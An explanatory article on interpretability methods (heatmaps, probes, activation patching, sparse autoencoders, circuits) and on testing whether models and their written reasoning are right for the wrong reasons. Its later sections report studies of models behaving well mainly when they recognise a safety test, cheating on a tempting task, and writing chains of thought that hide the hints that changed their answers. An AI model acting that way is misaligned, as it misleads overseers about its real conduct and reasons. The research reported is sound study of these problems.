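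Even a perfectly accurate heatmap shows only which part of an image the output depended on. If it highlights the corner of an X-ray, the network could be using the letters on a metal tag, the brightness of the metal or just the presence of a sharp edge. Each possibility can be tested with a different edit, such as changing the letters, dimming the metal or adding a plain rectangle of the same size.

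A highlighted region can also look irrelevant when it is not. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that distinguishes two nickel compounds by their diffraction patterns. Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted regions that seemed empty instead of the bright diffraction spots. When the researchers shifted a pattern, the highlighted region moved with it, so the network was not simply responding to a fixed position in the image. They traced one such region to a gap between two zones of spots, which is a physical property of the pattern.

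A missing spot in a diffraction pattern can be evidence if another compound would have produced a spot there. Heatmaps for the nickel network and for the titanium network that used background noise could both show colour outside the bright signals. Determining which network relied on a wrong reason requires knowledge of diffraction and further tests.

Sometimes a model's behavior explains what a heatmap shows. Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps for a network that had learned to play a pinball video game better than people. Late in training, the heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches and barely marked the flippers, which a human player needs to keep the ball in play. The researchers learned how the network managed without the flippers by watching its games. It moved the ball to a switch and then nudged the table repeatedly, so that the ball kept crossing the switch and scoring.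 A real table would have registered a tilt after a few strong shoves, but the video game let the network continue indefinitely.

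## Testing what happens inside the network

A heatmap can show that an output depended on the corner of an X-ray, but not whether the network used the corner to identify the hospital. Anyone with a copy of the network can investigate further by recording every number it computes between the input and the output. These numbers aren't labeled, so researchers have to find out what information they contain and then test whether the output depends on that information.

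### Information that a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test whether some information is present there. To look for the hospital in the pneumonia network, a researcher would run several thousand films through it and record one layer's activity for each film as a list of numbers, h. She would then fit

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

choosing w and b so that p comes close to 1 for Mount Sinai's films and close to 0 for the NIH's. The network's own parameters stay fixed. If the probe also identifies the hospital on films that she held back, the layer contains information about it.

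The output may still not depend on that information. Suppose one unit in the layer responds to the hospital's metal token, and the next layer multiplies that unit's activity by zero. The probe can identify the hospital from this unit, even though the unit has no effect on the diagnosis. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) found that networks trained to compare sentences encoded grammatical properties, such as tense, that their task did not require.

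A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this problem to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time picked out parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, and even some experiments on a network's internal activity, can give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. A simple precaution is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If it does nearly as well there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned.

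*Mirage Probes* used probes to investigate whether vision-language models also produce mirages when given the image. The researchers couldn't observe this directly, so they used rough labels. If a model gave the same answer in very similar words with and without the image, they labelled the with-image reply "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't tell without the image, they labelled the with-image reply "non-mirage-like".

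They also had another model reword each question four times, and looked for questions where the rewording changed the model's reply from one kind to the other. This gave them pairs of replies about the same image and nearly the same question, so a probe trained on the pairs could not learn to separate them by topic. As a check, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which sees only the words of the replies, on a task where guessing would score 50%.

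| Model | Benchmark | Probe on internal activity | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The radiology results are fairly good evidence that the internal activity contains information beyond the wording. A lead of one or three points is not good evidence of this, especially since each test set had at most 100 examples. When the researchers trained on all their examples instead of the matched pairs, the text-only classifier beat this kind of probe on every benchmark. Another probe, which used the difference between a model's activity with and without the image, reached 96–97% on the radiology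 questions, but it had an advantage because the labels also came from comparing those two conditions.

*Mirage Probes* proposes that there are two kinds of image-free answers. In the first, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the second, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. Removing giveaway questions from a benchmark would deal with the first kind but not the second.

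To estimate how much a question's text helps, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to the correct answer a* after reading the question Q with its probability after reading only "What is the answer?":

log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on the radiology questions. The text of the radiology questions made the correct answer less likely, so the researchers suspect that false images are common there. They also had a model judge which questions a person could answer only by looking at the image. Such questions made up 98% of the radiology questions with mirage-like replies, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

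But 99% of the radiology questions with non-mirage-like replies also needed the image, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. Training separate probes on questions that did and did not need the image didn't improve the probes, though it might have if the two groups involved different mechanisms. Ahmed and colleagues note that the study had no condition with a wrong image. The researchers themselves call the distinction between the two kinds a hypothesis and their findings correlational. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the internal activity and seeing whether the answers change.

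### Overwriting one part of the calculation

In ablation, a researcher switches off part of a network by setting its activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures the change in the output. Activation patching instead brings in activity from another input:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same X-ray with and without a hospital marker.
2. Run the network on the film with the marker and save the activity of every unit.
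3. Run it on the film without the marker. When the calculation reaches the unit of interest, overwrite its value with the saved one and let the calculation continue.
4. Compare the result with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.

Suppose a network's score for "sick" is a + 2b + c − 2, where a responds to the lungs and b and c respond to the marker. A fourth unit, d, also responds to the marker, but the score ignores it. On the film without the marker, a is 0.5 and the other units are 0, so the score is −1.5. On the film with the marker, b, c and d are all 1, and the score is 1.5. The share of the difference that one patch restores is

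(patched score − score without marker) / (score with marker − score without marker).

| Unit patched into the film without the marker | Score | Share of the marker's effect |
|---|---|---|
| a (lungs) | −1.5 | 0 |
| b (marker) | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| c (marker) | −0.5 | 1/3 |
| d (marker) | −1.5 | 0 |

A probe would detect the marker equally well in b, c and d. Patching shows that the score depends on b and c but not on d.

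Ablation is simpler because it needs only one input, but its result depends on the replacement value. For the film with the marker, setting b to 0 lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5. If half of all films have the marker, b's average is 0.5, and setting b to that value lowers the score only to 0.5.

Ablation, like occlusion, can miss a unit when another does the same job. Patching can reveal such a unit. If either b or c is enough for an output of 1, copying an active b into a film without the marker raises the output from 0 to 1. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggested that this kind of redundancy explained why so few X-ray predictions changed when they switched off a text-sensitive attention head. Copying that head's activity from a film with text into one without text would have been a useful further test.

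A weakness of patching is that it can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. The risk is greatest when researchers patch a direction, a weighted combination of many units. They often do this because information tends to be spread over several units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how patching a direction can produce an effect that the network never has in ordinary use.

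A network with two units is enough to show this. Unit e responds to the marker but doesn't affect the score. The score equals unit f, which is 0 on every real film, so the marker has no effect on it. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights e and f equally. The film with the marker has e = 1 and f = 0, and the film without it has 0 for both. The patch splits the difference evenly between the units, giving e = 0.5 and f = 0.5, and the score rises to 0.5. This wrongly suggests that the network was using the marker, because the score rose only when the patch activated f, which is inactive on every real film.

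Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that explanations everyone would accept can also count as illusions by this standard. They blamed the troubling cases on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The example still suggests two easy checks. Patching both whole units at once gives e = 1, f = 0 and a score of 0, which exposes the mistake. Comparing the patch with the ordinary runs also exposes it, because if the marker makes no difference to the output, there is no effect for an internal unit to carry.

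### Neurons or learned features

Each unit in these examples has a single function. For years, most researchers thought that units in real networks were much less specialized. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, concluded that individual neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons.

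If so, a researcher first has to disentangle the patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes in a layer's activity h and computes a much longer list of features,

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁),

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activity as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. Training lowers

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as "text in the corner of a film".

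The drawback is that the researcher is now studying a reconstruction. It is never perfect, and the part it fails to capture may include the shortcut. Méloux and colleagues also say that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can find plausible patterns in random networks.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this disentangling had been unnecessary. He had helped to describe the original evidence for superposition, but now says that he and others misread it, and that flaws in the early networks and weak tools made neurons' functions look more muddled than they were. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90% of cases have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and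 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Part of the change is in what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see a connection, but the three might seem unrelated to someone who looked only at examples of text. He cautions that the 90% figure depends on such judgements and on how much weak activity one counts.

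In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses with interventions, such as switching neurons off, which makes this stronger evidence than plausible descriptions alone.

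A network can be hard to read even if its neurons are readable, because it may use so many of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and its prediction penalty rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. For the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues had used, the share was 12% when inneratom-ai counted all the active neurons.

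For someone looking for a wrong reason, the number of neurons matters more than the average quality of their labels, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every word. The search is manageable only if a particular decision depends on a small group of units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that such groups are as small when traced in neurons as in sparse autoencoder features, so researchers can often study the network's own neurons instead of an imitation of them.

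### Two routes to 95

A circuit is a group of internal units, and the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour of a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it calculated 36 + 59. They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate parts of the model. Then they mapped how its features affected one another during this calculation, and tested parts of the map by suppressing features in the original model.

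Haiku computed the sum along parallel paths. One estimated its size at roughly 92. Another worked only with the last digits and had a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

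The written account is therefore a poor guide to the computation. Haiku's training data contain many explanations of how people add, so the model can produce one without access to its own circuit. The circuit probably developed because it helped Haiku predict correct sums.

The parallel method is unfamiliar, but it is not clearly a wrong reason, because it gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one of them can be that close to the estimate. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the circuit gives 95. An estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85, and the answer would have been wrong by 10.

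A tester who knows the circuit therefore knows what kind of errors to look for. If it works as described, wrong answers should tend to be off by multiples of 10, and they should be more common where the estimates are poor, perhaps with longer numbers. A method that works across the whole range where people rely on it isn't a shortcut just because teachers wouldn't recommend it. But if people need exact answers to sums outside that range, any correct answers the method gives there are right for the wrong reason.

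The map may be incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues said their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are among the successes.

More than one explanation of a network may also look correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and other colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed the same intervention tests. For example, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of A and B is true can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both descriptions always give the same output, and the activity of the units inside the network may fit either one.

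This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm, but a tester often doesn't need a unique explanation. Both descriptions of a circuit may give the same answer about whether the output depends on a hospital marker. If they don't, the tester needs an experiment for which their predictions differ. Model C from the thousand X-rays used both the marker and the disease. A circuit with only its marker unit and a circuit with only its disease unit would each agree with the full model on most X-rays, but the conflict cases would show that both circuits are incomplete. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

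### Removing a shortcut without conflict cases

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a circuit to correct a classifier whose training data contained no conflict cases. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. The researchers trained it on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on a balanced set with men and women in both professions. Before the correction, it identified the profession in 62% of cases, while its answers matched the person's gender in 87%.

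Their method, called SHIFT, first found the 67 sparse autoencoder features that most affected the classifier's output. A person then read examples of text that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession. When the researchers switched those off, accuracy on the profession rose to about 88%, and agreement with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. After further training on the same unbalanced biographies with those features still off, accuracy reached 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

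The balanced biographies served only to measure the result. The correction relied on a person's judgement of what each feature meant, so the method is useful when nobody has a suitable set of conflict cases. The test was fairly easy, though, because pronouns and women's names are simple to recognise. A person could not have made the same judgement about the imperceptible image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

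In the same experiment, switching off neurons worked less well, with an accuracy of about 75%, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose them. In 2024, this result supported the case for sparse autoencoders. But the experiment used only one small model, and the later results on neurons make it doubtful that sparse autoencoders are generally better.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into a standard test and replaced the human judge with a language model. This allows many more comparisons, but the test also depends on the language model's judgement of what is relevant.

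More recent work looks for behaviours that the auditor doesn't already know about. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the retraining had introduced. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

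They also examined models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, a network that scores well after a shortcut has been switched off may still contain the information, and some other input could bring it back into use.

### Good conduct that depends on recognising a test

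A language model may behave well in a safety test because it picks up a cue that it is being tested. It then does the right thing for the wrong reason, much like a model that bases a diagnosis on a hospital's metal token in an X-ray. In ordinary use the cue may be missing, and the model may behave differently. It is hard to build a conflict case, where good behaviour is called for but the cue is absent, because anything the developer builds is also a test and may contain the cue.

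Interventions offer a way round this. The developer finds a direction v in the model's internal activity that distinguishes situations it represents as tests from situations it represents as real. She then runs the safety tests again while subtracting some of that direction at each step,

h → h − αv,

where α sets the strength. If the model's conduct gets worse, the internal signs of recognising a test may have been contributing to its good behaviour.

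Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on several Claude models. *Evaluation Awareness*, its April 2026 summary of findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but had a limited effect on deception. In Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. The Mythos Preview summary also shows why a model's written comments are an unreliable substitute for such experiments. Mythos Preview remarked on being tested about 30% more often than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this more to a rise in refusals and a change in their phrasing than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

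Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment for its system card on Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026. It also studied "grader awareness", internal signs that the model represents its work as something that will be scored. These signs became more common during training and were weaker in deployment settings. Suppressing them changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. This is direct evidence that the model's behaviour depended on them, though the change wasn't necessarily for the worse.

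An increase in bad behaviour after suppression could have other causes. Subtracting a large enough vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the developer needs to compare the result with an equally large change in a random direction, just as the grey patch served as a control for the metal token. Safety tests also tend to involve dangerous or suspicious requests, so the direction may partly represent danger. Suppressing it could then make the model more likely to help with misuse because it no longer detects the harm. The developer can check this by suppressing the direction on harmful requests that show no sign of being a test.

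A small effect is equally hard to interpret, because the model may represent tests in several ways and the developer may have suppressed only one of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, which reads the model's internal activity at one point in the text, without changing it, and translates it into a written description. In one long simulation, an early version of the model talked for months with a user who had become dependent on it. It handled the conversations well and kept directing the user towards other people and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but at several points the descriptions included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example".

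Like a probe, these descriptions show a possible wrong reason. The model might have given the same advice without any internal sign of a grader, and finding out would require an intervention.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored 43% of the audit transcripts as cases where internal signs of recognising a test were connected to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the card gives little information about how, or how much, this recognition changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises 43% of tests but behaves the same whether or not it recognises them would be less worrying than one that recognises 5% and behaves well only in those.

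People who can't see a model's internal activity can still change its input. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and the added line also implies that the model's behaviour matters. An experimenter could separate the effect of that hint from the effect of recognising a test by adding a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a benchmark.

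## Checking the reasons a language model gives in writing

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can give its reasons in words. Many models write out a line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. Developers have models do this mainly because it improves the answers. The chain of thought is also the easiest place to look for a wrong reason, because reading it doesn't require access to the network's internal activity.

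John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes reasoning as linking steps that follow from one another to reach a sound conclusion. A chain of thought can have that form without being the process that led to the answer. A reader therefore has to check whether the text is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its steps are valid, and also whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the answer. The text can have either property without the other.

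Suppose someone asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and the prompt includes an answer key. All four models in this table correctly answer 1/4.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model divides 16 and 64 by 16 and writes that it did. | The model copies the key but writes that it divided 16 and 64 by 16. |
| Unsound | The model crosses out the 6 in both numbers and writes that it did. | The model copies the key but writes that it crossed out the 6 in both numbers. |

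Anyone who knows fractions can see which texts are unsound, because crossing out a shared digit happens to work for 16/64 but turns 16/62 into 1/2 instead of 8/31. The models in each row write the same thing, so a tester can find the unfaithful texts only by changing something, for example by putting a wrong answer in the key.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added numbers by carrying the 1 was sound but unfaithful, because its addition circuit did not carry the 1. When a model supports a correct answer with details of an image nobody attached, its explanation is neither sound nor faithful.

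### Correct physics answers with mistakes in the working

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) checked whether physics solutions by three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were sound. They chose 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection that was still hard for such models, and left out multiple-choice questions because a model could guess the answers. Each model answered every question in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Physicists checked 174 of them, and two AI models debated all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each verdict.

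Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. But the group counted any false statement as an error, even one the model later corrected. In eight of the 24, the mistake was in an approach the model abandoned or a claim it repaired. In seven, it was in a side remark. In another seven, it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the result. One model, for instance, used the same wrong factor in two places, and the errors cancelled out.

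In the remaining two solutions, about 1% of the correct ones, the argument for the answer failed. For one question, about a mathematical description of a violin with a mute on its bridge, part of the answer was whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The AI model's answer was "down", based on an argument that an amplitude goes down. That was the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency.

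The other question was how many of a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, lie below 14. The model reached the correct answer, three, from the false premise that every eigenvalue except zero occurs twice. It counted zero and one such pair. The supposed pair is really two different numbers, about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14. If the limit had been 11.8, the correct answer would have been two. The model's reasoning could not have led to that answer, because two equal numbers always fall on the same side of a limit.

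Yeadon and colleagues present these two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how often such failures happen. The count of 24 is also uncertain. The physicists and the AI debate agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 labels himself. The human and AI checkers also had the reference answers, which may have made them overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached the correct answer.

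Even in the two failures, the bad arguments may not have produced the answers. The model might have learned from its training data that adding a mute lowers frequencies, and then written an argument to fit that answer.

### What graders do with the correct answer

Hiring physicists to grade the reasoning of AI models is expensive, so developers often use other AI models as graders and commonly give them the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether having the answer helps. They scored eight AI graders by averaging the share of faulty solutions each grader flagged and the share of error-free solutions it passed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The graders averaged 0.637 without the correct answer and 0.796 with it.

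When graders had the reference answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by about 30 percentage points. But for the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer despite errors, the share they flagged fell by about 8 points. With so few solutions, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3.

A grader who knows the correct answer can tell that a solution with a different answer must go wrong somewhere, without reading any of it. When the answers match, the comparison gives no information about where the working might be faulty. A simple program that only compared answers would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all 130 error-free ones, for a score of

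(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 ≈ 0.89.

It would beat the average AI grader and miss all 24 errors behind correct answers.

The group then gave seven of the graders false reference answers. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong answer, the share of faulty solutions that graders flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a grader had earlier found the exact faulty step without help. Graders passed 98 of these solutions when told that the wrong answer was correct, but only two when given the true answer. Strong graders were no less susceptible to false answers. Claude Fable 5, the best of them when it had no reference answer, went from flagging 83% of the faulty solutions to flagging 19%.

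False reference answers also made graders find errors that weren't there. Graders flagged error-free solutions 58 percentage points more often when given a conflicting false answer than when given the true one. In 83% of the new flags, they blamed a step in the middle of the working. Only the reference answer had changed, so these verdicts were unfaithful as well as wrong.

This can happen without anyone trying to mislead a grader. Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer to be incorrect or physically meaningless for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. A grader's verdict on the reasoning is therefore more trustworthy if the grader gives it before seeing the answer.

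For formal logic, a program can replace the grader. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a very simple formal language, and a checker found the first real mistake in each. Models often rejected steps they had written when shown them in isolation. In the physics study, however, reading one step at a time made graders slightly worse (0.614 against 0.637), partly because each extra verdict could be a false alarm.

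### Why small models seem so much worse

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports that 50–69% of the correct answers from three small models came with flawed reasoning. This is far above the 16% in the physics study and the 1% in which the argument failed.

Model strength probably explains a good part of the gap. Advani tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than the three models in the physics study. They did badly even on far easier questions, such as school mathematics problems and questions that combine two facts from Wikipedia.

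The definition of "flawed" also matters. Three AI judges scored each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and Advani counted a solution as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75, so it counts as flawed. A ten-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.9, so it doesn't, although Yeadon and colleagues would have counted it among their errors. A four-step solution with two half marks also averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, even if both flaws are minor. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because the model had not fully justified it.

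Some of the flaws may also be mistakes by the judges, which were older models such as GPT-4o-mini. The worst grader in the physics study flagged 92% of the error-free solutions. Advani's judges had easier material and agreed with each other fairly well, so their error rate was probably much lower. Finding out how much of the gap remains would require applying one definition and one set of graders to both groups of models.

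Advani gives the example of a model asked to find 15% of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12. The answer is right, but both steps are wrong, so the written reasoning is unsound. It also looks unfaithful, because multiplying 80 by 0.2 gives 16, and something else must have led to 12.

### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Usually the text contains no such clue, so a tester has to supply a reason and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7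 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints. It then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

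acknowledgement rate = influential hints that the model acknowledged / all influential hints.

The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied little with model size but a lot with the kind of hint.

| What the hint said about the wrong option | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
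| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

A sixth kind of hint, which always put the wrong option first, rarely changed an answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 score. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become more candid, because Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, the judge accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgement, and the company providing access to the model may have updated it. The choice of judge alone can change a result substantially. A procedure that combined keyword searches with three other AI judges raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%.

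Someone who reads only the final answer will see far fewer signs of the hint. Keyword searches found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

All of these hints pointed to wrong answers. Hints that point to the right answer are more relevant to the problem of right answers with wrong reasons, but there is much less evidence about them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, models are least likely to mention a cue when it helps them, and readers who see a correct answer have no reason to look for one.

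### Asking the same question in reverse

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary questions, which seldom come with a hint. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126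 times.

The reversed question is a conflict case because geography and a habit of saying no lead to different answers. For the first question, they lead to the same answer and the argument about hemispheres is sound, so only the reversed question shows that the habit may have influenced the model's answers.

Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

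1. Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points across similar questions.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one where this leaning gives the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
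| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short limit on its reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure, 0.04%, is only two pairs, yet Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge three quarters of the hints that changed its answer. The results are compatible because the percentages have different denominators. A hint test includes only the answers that a known cue changed, whereas the reversed-question test includes every pair, including many in which no cue was strong enough to change the answer. The reversed-question test also misses any hidden influence that does not produce a contradiction, so the reasoning in the other 99.96% of pairs was not necessarily faithful.

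The contradictions could also arise because reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons faithfully from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues cannot rule this out. But probing showed that the model's internal activity partly encoded the leaning before it had written any reasoning, which fits better with the model deciding first and writing its argument afterwards.

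The group also found unsound reasoning of this kind in solutions to hard mathematics problems. Models sometimes used a clearly illogical step to reach a correct answer and presented the solution as a proof. When the group showed the models that step in a separate conversation, the models classified it as illogical.

### Spoiling a step in the reasoning

Testers can also change the text of the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing after the third sentence of ten, the other seven were probably not needed to reach it. They point out that this doesn't make those sentences unfaithful. A person who already knows an answer, for example, can still honestly explain why it is right.

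Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, spoiled a step instead of cutting the text short. They began with questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, then:

1. changed one step, for example from 2 to 7 in a calculation, or inserted a confident claim that a wrong option was correct;
2. deleted everything after it;
3. had the model continue from there.

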